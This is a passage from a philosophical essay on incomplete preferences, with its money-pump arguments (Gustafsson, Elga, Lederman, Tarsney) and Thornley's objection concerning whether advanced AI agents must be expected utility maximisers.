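The two sides disagree about L and R themselves. Someone who takes R over L+ can't be indifferent between L and R, since L+ ≻ L and L ∼ R would imply L+ ≻ R. They must have a preferential gap between L and R, even though the two tickets offer identical chances of identical careers. Francis and Gustafsson use transitivity and two further assumptions to prove that there can be no such gap.

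The first is the sure-thing principle. If two gambles yield the same outcome in some states, an agent should compare them by considering only the other states. The second concerns pairs of outcomes where one is at least as good as the other in every respect the agent cares about. For such a pair, the agent should be indifferent between a fair coin that gives the better one on heads and a fair coin that gives it on tails. Call that being coin-flip indifferent between the two outcomes. Let N be unemployment, which scores (−5, −5) and is worse than both careers in every respect. The person is then coin-flip indifferent between A and N, and between B and N. Now consider four more tickets for the urn:

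| Ticket | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| K₁ | A | B | N |
| K₂ | N | B | A |
| K₃ | B | N | A |
| K₄ | B | A | N |

K₁ and K₂ both yield B on white and swap A and N on the other two balls, so the person is indifferent between them. The person is likewise indifferent between K₂ and K₃, which both yield A on blue and swap B and N, and between K₃ and K₄, which both yield B on red and swap A and N. By transitivity, K₁ ∼ K₄. Both yield N on blue, so by the sure-thing principle we can ignore blue. On the other balls, K₁ yields A on red and B on white, and K₄ yields B on red and A on white. This is the choice between L and R, so L ∼ R, and therefore L+ ≻ R.

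One might object that the assumption about coin flips amounts to stochastic dominance. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the case against stochastic dominance came entirely from incomparable prizes, whereas this assumption covers only comparable ones. If the assumption fails, we can hardly reason from probabilities. A second objection is that if we can compare both A and B with N, we could rank A and B by how far each is above N. But the two distances need not be on the same scale, just as u₁ and u₂ have no common scale.

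A defender of R therefore has to give up transitivity or the sure-thing principle, unless they abandon ordinary reasoning about chances even for comparable prizes. Some people already reject the sure-thing principle because it conflicts with a common pattern of choices between risky and safe gambles that the economist Maurice Allais described. Giving up transitivity looks worse. Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019) argues that the money pump against agents who violate transitivity is more serious than the one against agents with preference gaps. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* treats the puzzle as an impossibility result, in which several plausible constraints on decision theory can't all be true. Given that choice, statewise maximality looks like the one to drop, as Francis and Gustafsson also conclude. They add that their conclusion holds only if incomplete preferences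 are rational, which they think is far from clear.

### The dominance argument against incompleteness

An agent that takes L+ still faces a weaker principle, which Lederman (2023) calls negative dominance in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. Under this principle, an agent should prefer gamble X to gamble Y only if it prefers some possible outcome of X to some possible outcome of Y. An agent that prefers L+ to R satisfies the principle because it prefers A+, a possible outcome of L+, to A, a possible outcome of R. Lederman shows that negative dominance is compatible with stochastic dominance, so opaque sweetening gives no reason to reject negative dominance.

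It does conflict with comparing gambles by a set of utility functions. For instance, the person prefers a coin flip between law and the clarinet to C, the orchestra's legal job, but doesn't prefer either career to C. Lederman's example is a consumer who would like one more apple and one more orange but doesn't know how to trade one fruit for the other. They don't prefer giving up two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges, to keeping what they have. A coin flip between the two trades gains one of each fruit on average. Should they prefer the flip to keeping what they have? Lederman observes that the consumer will get only one of its outcomes, and they prefer neither to what they already have.

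Lederman's main theorem shows that, if preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes, negative dominance conflicts with the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The conflict depends on the shape of the gaps. It arises because an average of two options that are each incomparable with C can be better than C, which Lederman argues is natural for an agent that treats apples and oranges symmetrically. Lederman develops a consistent theory that keeps the gaps and negative dominance but gives up independence.

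That might look like an easy way out. Tarsney and colleagues make it harder by replacing independence with a premise about what is good for people, so that the argument is now about which outcomes are better overall. Suppose that law and the clarinet are incomparable for each of two people, Dana and Eli, and that one coin decides both careers:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Dana A, Eli B | Dana B, Eli A |
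| Second | Dana A+, Eli A | Dana B, Eli B |

The argument has five premises.

1. Incomparability carries over from a life to the world. If two outcomes differ only in that Dana has A in one and B in the other, the outcomes are incomparable too. The same is true for Eli. So each mixed outcome, where one person has A and the other B, is incomparable with both having A and with both having B.
2. Small changes don't close a gap. One can slightly improve or worsen one person's life in the outcome where both have law, and it will still be incomparable with the mixed outcomes. (The table shows an improvement to Dana's life. The argument works equally well with a worsening.)
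3. Both lotteries are among the things that "better overall" can compare.
4. Negative dominance is true of betterness. Each outcome of the second lottery is incomparable with each outcome of the first, so the second lottery is not better.
5. Suppose that everyone is equally likely to exist under either of two lotteries. If one of them gives each person at least as good a chance of a life at any given level, and gives someone a better chance, then it is better overall. Tarsney and colleagues call this principle Personal Good. Eli's chances are the same in both lotteries and Dana's are better in the second, so the second lottery is better.

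The last two premises give opposite verdicts, so if all five are true, A and B can't be incomparable after all.

Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument by replacing Dana and Eli with groups of people, so that it applies to outcomes that are incomparable for other reasons, such as trade-offs between total welfare and equality. If B stands for never existing, the argument also counts against views on which a world with an added person is incomparable with the same world without them. Given a complete ranking of outcomes, further assumptions, including transitivity and stochastic dominance, imply a complete ranking of lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities.

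### Which premise to give up

The first premise is hard to deny. If A and B are incomparable for Eli, and which one he gets makes no difference to anyone else, it isn't clear what could make one outcome better overall. Hedden shows that ranking one outcome above another because it is better for one person and not worse for the other leads to cycles. That reasoning therefore can't establish that the outcome where Dana has A+ and Eli has A is better than the one where Dana has A and Eli has B. The second premise describes what a gap is, and the argument needs only one case in which it holds.

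Some egalitarians reject Personal Good. Suppose one gamble uses a coin flip to decide whether two people get the same benefit or both get nothing. An alternative uses the flip to decide which of them gets a slightly larger benefit, while the other gets nothing. Each person's prospects are better under the alternative, but one might still prefer the first gamble because it guarantees equality. This reasoning doesn't help much in the present case, where the second lottery has the more equal outcomes. Tarsney and colleagues also find no link between these egalitarian reasons and incompleteness, though they report that Bader would give up Personal Good.

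Personal Good can also conflict with negative dominance when there is no limit to how many people might exist. In one such lottery, the nth state has probability ⅓ × (⅔)ⁿ⁻¹ and contains groups of 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ people. Everyone in the largest group has a life worth −1, and everyone else has a life worth +1. Each possible person has a two-thirds chance of a good life if they exist, but the total is −1 in every state. If we reverse the signs, that chance falls to one-third and the total is +1 in every state. Personal Good implies that the first lottery is better. If total welfare measures how good an outcome is, this is incompatible with negative dominance. So at least one of the two principles fails in such cases even if the ranking of outcomes is complete, and whichever one fails has a weaker claim to hold everywhere else.

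Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural response for believers in incomparability is to give up negative dominance, and Francis and Gustafsson argue for doing so. In their example, with dollars changed to euros, a job comes with either €160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday, or a coin flip between €100,000 with 55 days and €200,000 with 5 days. The flip averages €150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holidays linearly should prefer the first package, even if they wouldn't prefer it to either of the flip's possible outcomes. Negative dominance forbids that preference, and Francis and Gustafsson say the principle reflects an "overall-ranking fetish", because it depends only on preferences between whole packages and not on the money and holidays themselves.

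Anyone who gives up negative dominance must also give up statewise maximality, and with it the permission to take R. If an agent's preference between gambles must rest on its preference between their outcomes in each state, it must also rest on a preference between some pair of outcomes. Schoenfield and Doody therefore can't respond in this way. Someone who already accepts L+ loses little, and on Broome's view that "better" is merely vague, a close substitute for negative dominance is available. One lottery is better than another only if, on every way of making "better" precise, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. If law is at least as good as the clarinet, the heads outcome of Dana and Eli's second lottery is better than both outcomes of the first. If the clarinet is better, the tails outcome is. Someone who believes in true gaps can't explain the preference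 for the second lottery that way, and has to rely on the argument that a gamble can be better in each respect without having a single outcome that is better overall.

Another problem arises when the agent can choose again. The person must prefer L+ to R before the coin lands, but need not prefer L+'s outcome to R's afterwards. If the coin lands heads, they hold A+ and can swap it for B without going against their preferences. If it lands tails, they can likewise swap B+ for A. If they swap, they end up with what R would have given them, even though they preferred L+ to R at the start.

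## Permissible choices that add up to a loss

The person who chooses ticket L+ and then swaps its prize gives up a €1,000 advantage in two steps, neither of which goes against their preferences. Something similar can happen without a coin. Suppose a firm offers the person the law job, A. If they let the offer lapse, they will choose next month between the clarinet job, B, and a law job that pays €1,000 less, A−. They know all this from the start, and their preferences won't change in the meantime.

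A decision tree sets out such choices in order, and each point where the agent chooses is called a node. This tree has two:

| Node | Options |
|---|---|
| 1 | take A, or go on to node 2 |
| 2 | take A−, or take B |

At node 1, maximality lets the person go on, because they may then get B, and they don't prefer A to B. At node 2, it lets them take A−, because they don't prefer B to A−. So they can end up with A− after turning down the same job at a higher salary. Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump and traces it to Chang. In its trading form, the person holds A, swaps it for B, and then swaps B for A−, which leaves the trader €1,000 richer. Someone indifferent between the two careers would avoid this loss, since they would prefer B to A− at node 2.

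### Three ways of facing a decision tree

The earliest money pump, from 1955, targeted preferences that run in a circle. In Gustafsson's version, a professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, the associate one to an assistant one at $6,000, and the assistant one to the full one. The dean charges $20 for each swap to a preferred contract. After three swaps the professor has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

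This professor chooses myopically, treating each choice as if it were the only one they would ever make. A sophisticated chooser predicts their own later choices and reasons backwards from them, a method known as backward induction. Say the professor knows that the dean will make exactly three offers. They can see that they would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave them with the full professorship and $60 less. They would rather stop at the assistant professorship, so they accept the first offer, refuse the second, and finish with a contract they prefer to the original. (Other trees can exploit circular preferences even when the agent has foresight.)

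A naive chooser surveys the whole tree, picks a plan with an acceptable outcome, and takes its first step without asking whether they will carry out the rest. At the next node they survey what is left and plan again.

In the career tree, a myopic person who holds A compares it with B and may swap, then compares B with A− and may swap again. A naive person sees that A, B and A− are all reachable and rules out A− because A is available. They may plan to give up A and end with B. But at node 2, A is no longer available, so A− is maximal, and naive choice permits them to abandon the plan and take it.

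A sophisticated person first tries to predict what they would choose at node 2. If they preferred B to A−, they could predict that they would take B, so node 1 would amount to a choice between A and B. If they preferred A− to B, node 1 would amount to a choice between A and A−, and they would take A. If they have a gap between A− and B, they can't make either prediction from their preferences alone. They might still be sure of choosing B because they know they always take the more musical option when they have no preference, but that prediction comes from knowing their habits.

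The person can use foresight even if they can't predict what they would choose at node 2. Going on can't lead to anything they prefer to A, and it might lead to A−, which is worse. Gustafsson's rule of precautionary backward induction generalizes this reasoning. Each option has a set of outcomes that the agent could reach through later choices that aren't irrational. It is irrational to choose X over Y if some outcome in X's set is less preferred than some outcome in Y's set, and no outcome in Y's set is less preferred than any outcome in X's. Here the sets are {A−, B} for going on and {A} for stopping, so the person should take A at node 1.

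### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

A money pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. It is non-forcing if no step is irrational but the agent could rationally refuse at least one. If neither option at node 2 is irrational, the single-souring pump is at most non-forcing, and the cautious rule blocks it altogether.

The trader can't rely on this pump to make money, because the person may keep B after swapping A for it, and then the trader has only exchanged one job for another. The person can also avoid the loss by taking A at node 1 or B at node 2, and neither choice would mean taking an option when they preferred another. They need only an extra rule for choosing when their preferences don't settle the matter. Gustafsson recognises this as a general weakness of non-forcing pumps.

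But a person who ends up with A− has still gone wrong somewhere, whether or not anyone profits, because they knew the whole tree and finished with a job they like less than one they could have had. Gustafsson, citing Broome's *Ethics out of Economics* (1999), takes it as a premise that such a sequence of choices is irrational. Gustafsson also thinks a sequence can't be irrational unless some choice in it is, or the agent's beliefs or preferences are at fault. People act at one moment at a time, so a ban on a sequence can't guide them unless it makes some choice within the sequence wrong.

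Wlodek Rabinowicz's counterexample fits the career example. u₂ ranks B above A, so letting A lapse is best on u₂. u₁ ranks A− above B, so taking A− at node 2 is best on u₁. Both functions rank A above A−. Each step is therefore best on some function, but no single function makes both best, so E-admissibility protects a myopic person no more than maximality does. Gustafsson replies that letting A lapse is best on u₂ only if the person expects to take B afterwards. Rabinowicz suggests supposing that they wrongly expect this. Gustafsson answers that the irrationality of the whole sequence would still not steer the person away from it at any moment.

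If one of the choices must be at fault, it is more plausibly the first. By node 2, A is gone, and the person doesn't prefer B to A−, so they have no reason to regret taking A−. They should instead regret letting A lapse. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent later does, so letting A lapse was a mistake even for someone who goes on to take B. That conclusion is harsh on a person who knows that they always take the more musical option. The argument also relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still open, which defenders of resolute choice reject.

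If Gustafsson is right about the first choice, the single-souring pump shows that an agent with gaps needs to be careful, and not that it needs to get rid of them. Hammond (1988), in *Orderly Decision Theory*, supplied a tree in which that kind of care is no help. Suppose the person must register with one of two agencies, each of which has two jobs to offer:

| Agency | Jobs |
|---|---|
| First | A− or B |
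| Second | A or B− |

Whichever agency they choose, they face two jobs between which they have no preference, and one of them is a worse-paid version of a job at the other agency. The cautious rule doesn't favor either agency, because A− on the first list is worse than A on the second, and B− on the second is worse than B on the first. This is the dual-souring pump. It is also non-forcing, since the person can get B from the first agency or A from the second. But to be sure of avoiding a loss, they have to remember why they registered. The only good reason to go to the first agency is to get the clarinet job, and under separability this reason no longer counts once they are there.

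### Two bets that guarantee $5

An agent can also miss out on a gain through a series of permissible choices. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) raises this objection against agents whose preferences are incomplete because of their beliefs. Suppose someone's evidence puts the probability of rain tomorrow anywhere between 10% and 80%. They care only about money, and every dollar matters to them equally. They know that they will soon be offered two bets, one straight after the other, and that their beliefs won't change in between.

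| Bets taken | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| First only | −$10 | +$15 |
| Second only | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

If p is the probability of rain, the first bet has an expected value of 15(1 − p) − 10p, or 15 − 25p dollars. That is $12.50 when p is 10% and −$5 when it is 80%. The second bet's expected value is 25p − 10 dollars, which rises from −$7.50 to $10 over the same range. Neither bet is consistently better or worse than no bet over that range. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore both permit a person who judges each bet by itself to refuse the first and then the second. That person gains nothing, though accepting both bets would have guaranteed $5.

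Nobody with a single probability p would reject both bets. The first is worth taking if p is below 60% and the second if p is above 40%, so at least one is always worth taking. Elga chose a wide range for convenience, and says that a suitable pair of bets can be found for any agent with an imprecise probability.

The same thing can happen with tastes. Lederman's consumer, who can't trade apples off against oranges, may refuse to give up two oranges for four apples and then refuse to give up two apples for four oranges. Accepting both trades would have left them with two more of each fruit.

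Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents have precise probabilities, because no rule for acting on imprecise ones is satisfactory. A rule that allows the person to refuse both bets is too lax. A rule that evaluates bets at the midpoint of the range, here 45%, forbids refusing both, but it would also have the person pay up to exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. Such a precise price is odd if the evidence is too vague to support a precise probability.

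Another proposal is that the person's choices narrow their beliefs. Refusing the first bet makes sense only if the probability of rain is at least 60%, so after refusing it they would have a range of 60% to 80%, and would take the second. Elga objects that by the same reasoning, someone who puts on a rain poncho should become more confident that it will rain, though their clothes are no evidence about the weather. (The objection has less force against tastes, which a person might reasonably settle by choosing.)

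Or the person could plan to take the second bet if they refuse the first. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has refused the first bet, and in another nobody offered it to her. The second bet pays the same in both, so Elga argues that rationality can't require her to take it in one and leave it optional in the other. This argument applies decision-tree separability to bets, and Elga uses the same example against the idea that only the sequence of refusals is irrational.

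### Replies to Elga

Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. In Levi's view, using one probability to guide a choice does not commit someone to using it for the next, and requiring this would make our judgements too rigid. Elga finds this implausible but admits to having no further argument, and only asks readers to imagine someone who turns down both bets.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that the rule against choosing dominated options doesn't fill the gap. Taking both bets is certainly better than taking neither, but the person never chooses between those two packages. They decide on the first bet, and then on the second. That is correct, but it is a weak defence of the person, since only their own next decision can keep them from getting the $5. Gustafsson answers a similar objection to the money pump against circular preferences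 by saying that the agent's own preferences make the better sequence unavailable.

Chandler also notes that Elga's calculation values the first bet as if the second weren't coming. The permissive rules still allow the person to refuse both bets when the second is taken into account. Suppose the person thinks they are equally likely to take the second bet whether or not they take the first. Then taking the first changes their expected winnings by what it is worth alone, which is −$5 if the probability of rain is 80%, so refusing it is still best on one of their probabilities. Once they have refused, refusing the second is best if the probability is 10%. Chandler proves that E-admissibility and maximality permit refusing both bets even if the person is certain that they will choose rationally later, remember what they did and keep the same beliefs.

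The cautious rule Γ-maximin, which picks the option with the best worst-case expected value, does better. A person who has taken the first bet will take the second, because both together guarantee $5, while the first alone could have an expected value as low as −$5. A person who has refused the first will also refuse the second, because its worst-case expected value is −$7.50. Looking ahead, they see that the first choice is between $5 and nothing, so they take both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that this rule escapes the argument. Backward induction succeeds here because comparing worst cases settles every later choice, whereas preferences with gaps can leave some open. However, Γ-maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. It also can't help someone torn between law and the clarinet, because their two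 utility functions have no common scale.

Precautionary backward induction seems to me a better answer, because it works for tastes as well. If the person takes the first bet, they may end up with a sure $5 or with the first bet alone. If they refuse it, they may end up with the second bet alone or with nothing. They prefer the $5 to nothing, and they have no other preference between an outcome of taking the first bet and an outcome of refusing it. So the rule requires them to take the first bet. They may then take or refuse the second, and neither choice leaves them with something worse than another outcome they could have reached.

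Sally's case is no objection to this, because the rule depends only on choices still to come. It permits her to refuse the second bet in both situations, but forbids her to refuse the first when she knows that the second is coming. Gustafsson considers the argument for the general rule slightly less conclusive than the argument for caution in the single-souring tree. An agent who follows either is predictable, and Gustafsson uses this to build a pump that does force a loss.

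## Gustafsson's money pump that compels a loss

The person holds the law job, A, and a trader will make them four offers, one after another. If they accept an offer, they get the job it names and the trader leaves. If they refuse all four, they keep A. They know the whole series in advance.

| Node | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A−, law for €1,000 less | go on to node 2 |
| 2 | A−−, law for €2,000 less | go on to node 3 |
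| 3 | B, the clarinet | go on to node 4 |
| 4 | B−, the clarinet for €1,000 less | keep A |

A still scores (10, 0) and B still scores (0, 10). Each €1,000 pay cut lowers both scores by 1, so A−− scores (8, −2). The person prefers more pay to less in the same career, but has no preference between any of these law jobs and either clarinet job.

The first two offers are just pay cuts, but Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this person to accept the first one. The scheme is called the Precaution Money Pump, and the reasoning starts from its last node.

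At node 4, the person chooses between B− and A. They prefer neither, so neither choice is irrational. At node 3, they can take B or go on. Going on might leave them with B−, which is worse than B, or with A, which they don't prefer to B, so the cautious choice is B. At node 2, they can therefore expect that going on would lead to B. They are in effect choosing between A−− and B, and again neither choice is irrational. At node 1, they can accept A− or go on. Going on might leave them with A−−, which is worse than A−, or with B, which they don't prefer to A−. The cautious choice is therefore A−, which is the job they already had at €1,000 a year less.

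The tree combines two single-souring pumps. At node 3, the agent can take B or go on to node 4 and choose between B− and A. At node 1, the agent can take A− or go on to node 2 and choose between A−− and continuing to node 3, where a cautious agent would take B. Caution prevents a loss in a single-souring pump, but here it causes one. Caution at node 3 closes the only route to A, and caution at node 1 then leaves the agent with A−, which is worse than A.

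Someone with complete preferences would avoid the loss. If they give u₁ a weight of more than one half, they prefer A to everything else in the tree and refuse all four offers. If they give it less than one half, they prefer B to everything else and wait for node 3.

Gustafsson notes that a trader can increase the loss by extending the scheme backwards until the person pays a large sum at the start. In the career example, the trader could put a new round before the old one, offering law for €2,000 less, law for €3,000 less, B and B−. Refusing all four would lead into the old round, where the person would accept A−. By the same reasoning as before, they now accept the €2,000 cut at once. Each further round adds €1,000 to the loss, up to a total of €8,000. A ninth round would fail because it relies on the person having no preference between the clarinet and law for €10,000 less, and at that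 salary they prefer the clarinet. Smaller steps would bring the loss closer to €10,000 but never beyond it. A person can therefore lose no more to this trader than the width of their gap.

### Reasoning about nodes one should never reach

*A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* describes a known weakness of working backwards through a tree. The method assumes that agents would stay rational, and keep trusting their own rationality, even at points they could reach only by acting irrationally. At node 4, the person would have just refused B, which the argument counts as irrational, so there is little reason to assume that they would choose rationally from then on. The paper avoids this problem by using trees in which working backwards always recommends a move that ends the series. The Precaution Money Pump is not such a tree, because at node 2 the person may go on.

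Gustafsson therefore gives a second argument, which assumes only that the person stays rational at nodes they can reach without an irrational choice. If they could reach node 4 that way, they might take B− there, which makes it irrational to refuse B at node 3, so they couldn't reach node 4 that way after all. If they could reach node 3 but no further, they would take B there. At node 2 they might then take either A−− or B, which makes it irrational to refuse A− at node 1, so they couldn't rationally reach node 3 either. If they could reach node 2 but no further, it would be irrational to refuse A−− there, so refusing A− at node 1 would amount to choosing A−− instead, which is irrational. So they can't rationally get past node 1. Doubts about unreachable nodes therefore don't defeat the argument, and any weakness must lie in the call for caution.

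### The precaution principle

The pump relies only on what Gustafsson calls Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, a narrower principle than the general rule of precautionary backward induction. Suppose an agent can take X now, or go on to a choice between X− and Y. X− is a souring of X, the agent prefers X to X−, and it doesn't prefer Y to X−. If the agent knows all this, rationality requires it to take X. The pump applies this principle at node 3, where X is B and Y is A, and at node 1, where X is A− and Y is B.

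Four premises support this principle:

- The irrationality of single sourings: if an agent knows the tree, letting X lapse and then taking X− is an irrational sequence of choices.
- Rational decomposition: if an agent's beliefs and preferences are in order and it makes an irrational sequence of choices, at least one of those choices is irrational.
- Decision-tree separability: options given up earlier don't count.
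- Future-choice independence: whether an option, a belief or a preference is rational at a node does not depend on what the agent in fact chooses later.

The principles combine as follows in the simple tree where the person can have A now or choose later between A− and B. Suppose that they let A lapse without breaking any requirement of rationality, and imagine that they then take A−. Their beliefs and preferences up to that point would have been the same if they had taken B instead, so by future-choice independence these are still rational. The sequence of choices is irrational, so by decomposition one of the two choices must be. Taking A− isn't irrational, because the person doesn't prefer B to it and, by separability, it no longer matters that they could have had A. So letting A lapse was irrational. By future-choice independence, it was just as irrational if they go on to take B. This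 contradicts the supposition, so letting A lapse always breaks some requirement of rationality.

The trader has paid for something they could have kept for free, although they knew all the offers beforehand, and Gustafsson counts that as irrational. But rationality required the choice that led to the loss, and nothing is wrong with the trader's beliefs. The fault must then lie in their preferences, so rational preferences are complete.

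Gustafsson claims that preferences are irrational if they would force a loss in some possible situation, not that anyone is likely to meet such a trader or that complete preferences are useful. On this view, a person has complete preferences if they would arrive at a ranking whenever they compared two things. They don't need to have an opinion about every pair of options already, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum.

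A defender of preferential gaps can keep the gap and reject a premise, since the argument shows only that the gap is inconsistent with the premises taken together. They can also object that the argument uses caution oddly. Caution was meant to keep you from ending up with a worse version of something you could have had, but in this tree the cautious person is certain to end up with one.

### Sourings on both sides

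The pump needs a pay cut that leaves the person undecided when applied to either the clarinet option or the law option. Gustafsson gets this from the symmetry of souring sensitivity, the assumption that a gap which survives small losses on one side also survives them on the other. He argues that a gap comes from some perplexity about how the two options compare, and that this perplexity should be symmetrical.

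One can do better than that for an agent with a set of utility functions. If the agent has a gap between law and the clarinet, the clarinet scores higher than law on at least one function. If a cut to the clarinet salary lowers that score by less than the margin between them, the clarinet still scores higher on that function, and law still scores higher on another. So the gap remains after a small enough loss to either option.

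The argument assumes that losses can be as small as one likes. An agent that cares only about whole units of something might have no small enough loss, but the trader could instead offer it a small chance of losing one unit. The trader would then profit only some of the time, though still at no risk. The assumption is harder to defend for someone who can't compare existing with never having existed, because nothing counts as a slightly worse version of never having existed. Gustafsson sets this case aside by limiting the theory to outcomes that an agent might face in a decision. That seems fair here, and careers, holidays and sums of money don't raise the problem. Anyone with ordinary gaps in their preferences will have to reject one of the four premises instead of this assumption.

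### Must one of the choices be at fault?

Sometimes two acts are each acceptable but doing both is not. Suppose that either of two pills would cure you but both together would kill you. If you are going to take neither, taking the red pill would be an improvement, and so would taking the blue one, but it doesn't follow that you may take both. Gustafsson points out that such cases don't threaten decomposition when the choices come one after another, because once you have swallowed the red pill, taking the blue one is a mistake. Warren Quinn's self-torturer accepts a long series of payments for increases in pain too small to notice and ends up in agony. The self-torturer's preferences are cyclic, so the fault can lie in them rather than in decomposition.

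Rabinowicz's counterexample is more troublesome. In it, one utility function supports letting A lapse and another supports taking A−. Rabinowicz could grant Gustafsson's reply that the irrationality of the whole sequence does not steer the person away from it at any moment. A judgment about a finished sequence may be true even if it doesn't help someone partway through, just as it can be true that a person's testimony over two days was inconsistent.

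But to help an agent avoid the loss, a ban on the sequence would most naturally apply at the last step, making it wrong to take A− once A is no longer available. One of the choices in the sequence would then be wrong, so we could keep decomposition but would have to reject separability. Rejecting decomposition also doesn't stop the pump for anyone who finds caution compelling in itself. Gustafsson notes that assuming the precaution principle outright makes three of the premises unnecessary, including decomposition.

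Future-choice independence is easier to accept, though Gustafsson did not always hold it. In 2016, he argued that taking A− makes it irrational to have let A lapse, but that letting A lapse would have been permissible if the person had then taken B. Ralf Bader has suggested much the same. On that view, the trader can't force a loss, because the person could refuse all four offers, keep A, and turn out to have been rational throughout. But someone deciding at node 1 can use only what they believe at that point about their later choices. Future-choice independence allows them to use those beliefs, which matter a good deal.

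### An agent that knows what it will pick

The person can refuse the first three offers, then refuse the fourth at node 4 and keep A, so it is unclear why they should pay €1,000 to avoid that choice.

The answer depends on separability. The person turned down B a moment earlier, but by separability that no longer counts at node 4. They also don't prefer A to B−, so they have no reason there to refuse B−. Since neither choice at node 4 is a bad one, being able to keep A doesn't guarantee that they will.

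Suppose a person always takes the law job when they have no preference, and is certain that they always will. Gustafsson holds that the precaution principle still applies to them, because its derivation assumes nothing about what the agent expects. They must therefore take B at node 3, even if they are sure that they would keep A at node 4. At node 2, their habit would then lead them to take A−− instead of going on to B, so at node 1 they accept A−. On this account, their certainty could help only if it would be irrational to break the habit at node 4, and separability rules that out.

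But the person might treat their own later choices like any other uncertain event, without holding that it would be irrational to break the habit. Say that whenever they have no preference, they take the course that leads towards law with probability q. Their prospects on reaching each node, in expected scores on u₁ and u₂, are then as follows:

| On reaching | q = 0.99 | q = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
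| Node 4 | (9.89, 0.09) | (8.35, 1.35) |
| Node 3 | (9.79, 0.19) | (7.10, 2.65) |
| Node 2 | (9.79, 0.19) | (7.86, −1.30) |

If q is 0.99, going on from node 2 scores higher on both functions than A−− (8, −2), so the person refuses A−−. At node 1, going on scores higher on both functions than A− (9, −1), so they prefer to refuse A− and will probably keep the original job. If q is 0.85, they have no preference at node 2 and are likely to take A−−. A− then scores higher on both functions than going on from node 1, so they should accept it.

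So paying €1,000 at node 1 is sensible for someone who might drift into A−−, but wasteful for someone who almost certainly won't. It makes most sense for an agent that has no idea how it will pick, since it has no probabilities to calculate with.

The steady person can reject the irrationality of single sourings. Suppose that, against all expectation, they refuse B at node 3 and then take B− at node 4. By that premise, the sequence is irrational whatever they believed. They can reply that they took a tiny risk for a good prospect and were unlucky, like someone who sensibly declines expensive insurance on a cheap phone and then drops it. Gustafsson could answer that their own later choice caused the loss, not chance. But by separability that choice was blameless, so it is hard to see why it should count against the earlier one more than bad luck would. The premise looked the safest of the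 four. It is safe if the agent should have expected the loss, but doubtful if the agent had good reason to expect to choose otherwise.

### Thornley's objection

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a wider objection. He argued that no theorem shows that an agent must either behave as if it maximised expected utility or sometimes throw away things it values. Several writers on AI safety had claimed that such theorems exist, and had inferred that advanced AI systems would be expected utility maximisers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives expected utility maximisation from the axioms and has nothing to do with losses. The complete class theorem, which is also often cited, does concern strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

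Money-pump arguments connect the axioms with losses, but only by assuming substantive premises that may be false. Completeness matters most among the axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all rely on it.

Thornley rejects the premise that an agent must ignore what it has turned down. An agent could instead follow a rule of never choosing an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it turned down earlier. In the four offers, this rule forbids a person who has refused B from taking B−, so at node 4 they keep A. It also forbids a person who has refused A− from taking A−−, so at node 2 they go on. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to A or B. Since they prefer A to A− and don't prefer A− to B, the same caution that led them to accept the pay cut now leads them to refuse it.

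Following the rule never requires acting against a preference, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can look ahead. Any finite tree with known outcomes has at least one outcome to which the agent prefers no other, here A or B, and the agent can choose the path that leads to it. An agent that didn't look ahead could turn down A, then B, and be left with A− and B−, both of which the rule forbids.

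*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts this criticism, together with a formal rule that Sami Petersen developed from the same idea, and concludes that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. This conclusion is a little hasty. Thornley shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid the loss, but it might do so by following a rule that it has no good reason to follow.

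In an online reply, Gustafsson objects that the rule is an instance of resolute choice, since it gives up separability. He argues that even an agent who remembers perfectly what it turned down has no reason to rule out B− at node 4, because B is no longer available and the agent doesn't prefer A to B−. He adds that protection from money pumps doesn't justify the rule, since complete preferences would protect the agent too. He is right that they would. But if an agent can avoid money pumps either by having complete preferences or by following the rule, then avoiding them is no reason to choose one over the other. Gustafsson therefore needs an independent defence of separability to show that only complete preferences will do.

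Even a successful defence would settle less about artificial agents than about people. Thornley's target was the prediction that advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences, whereas Gustafsson concludes that rational agents ought to have them. Gustafsson sees no reason why ignoring past options should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. But if a designer could build an agent that follows the rule, that agent would keep the gaps in its preferences and refuse the first offer, whether or not following the rule is rational.

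## The veto rule and the case for contracting into complete preferences

The person facing Gustafsson's four offers can keep the law job more easily, without foresight or memory, by holding on to whatever they have unless they prefer what the trader offers. They don't prefer A−, A−−, B or B− to A, so they refuse all four offers and keep A.

Economists call this habit inertia. In 1986 Truman Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, removed completeness from a standard theory of choice under uncertainty and assumed instead that an agent has a status quo, which it gives up only for something it prefers. (The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't.)

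In the earlier case, the evidence leaves the clarinet's expected pay anywhere between €30,000 and €60,000. Suppose a lawyer and a clarinettist both care only about money and follow Bewley's rule. The lawyer will stay in law as long as it pays at least €30,000, while the clarinettist will move to law only if it pays more than €60,000. If law pays €45,000, they may stay in different careers only because they started there, even though they have the same tastes and evidence.

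### A committee whose members each hold a veto

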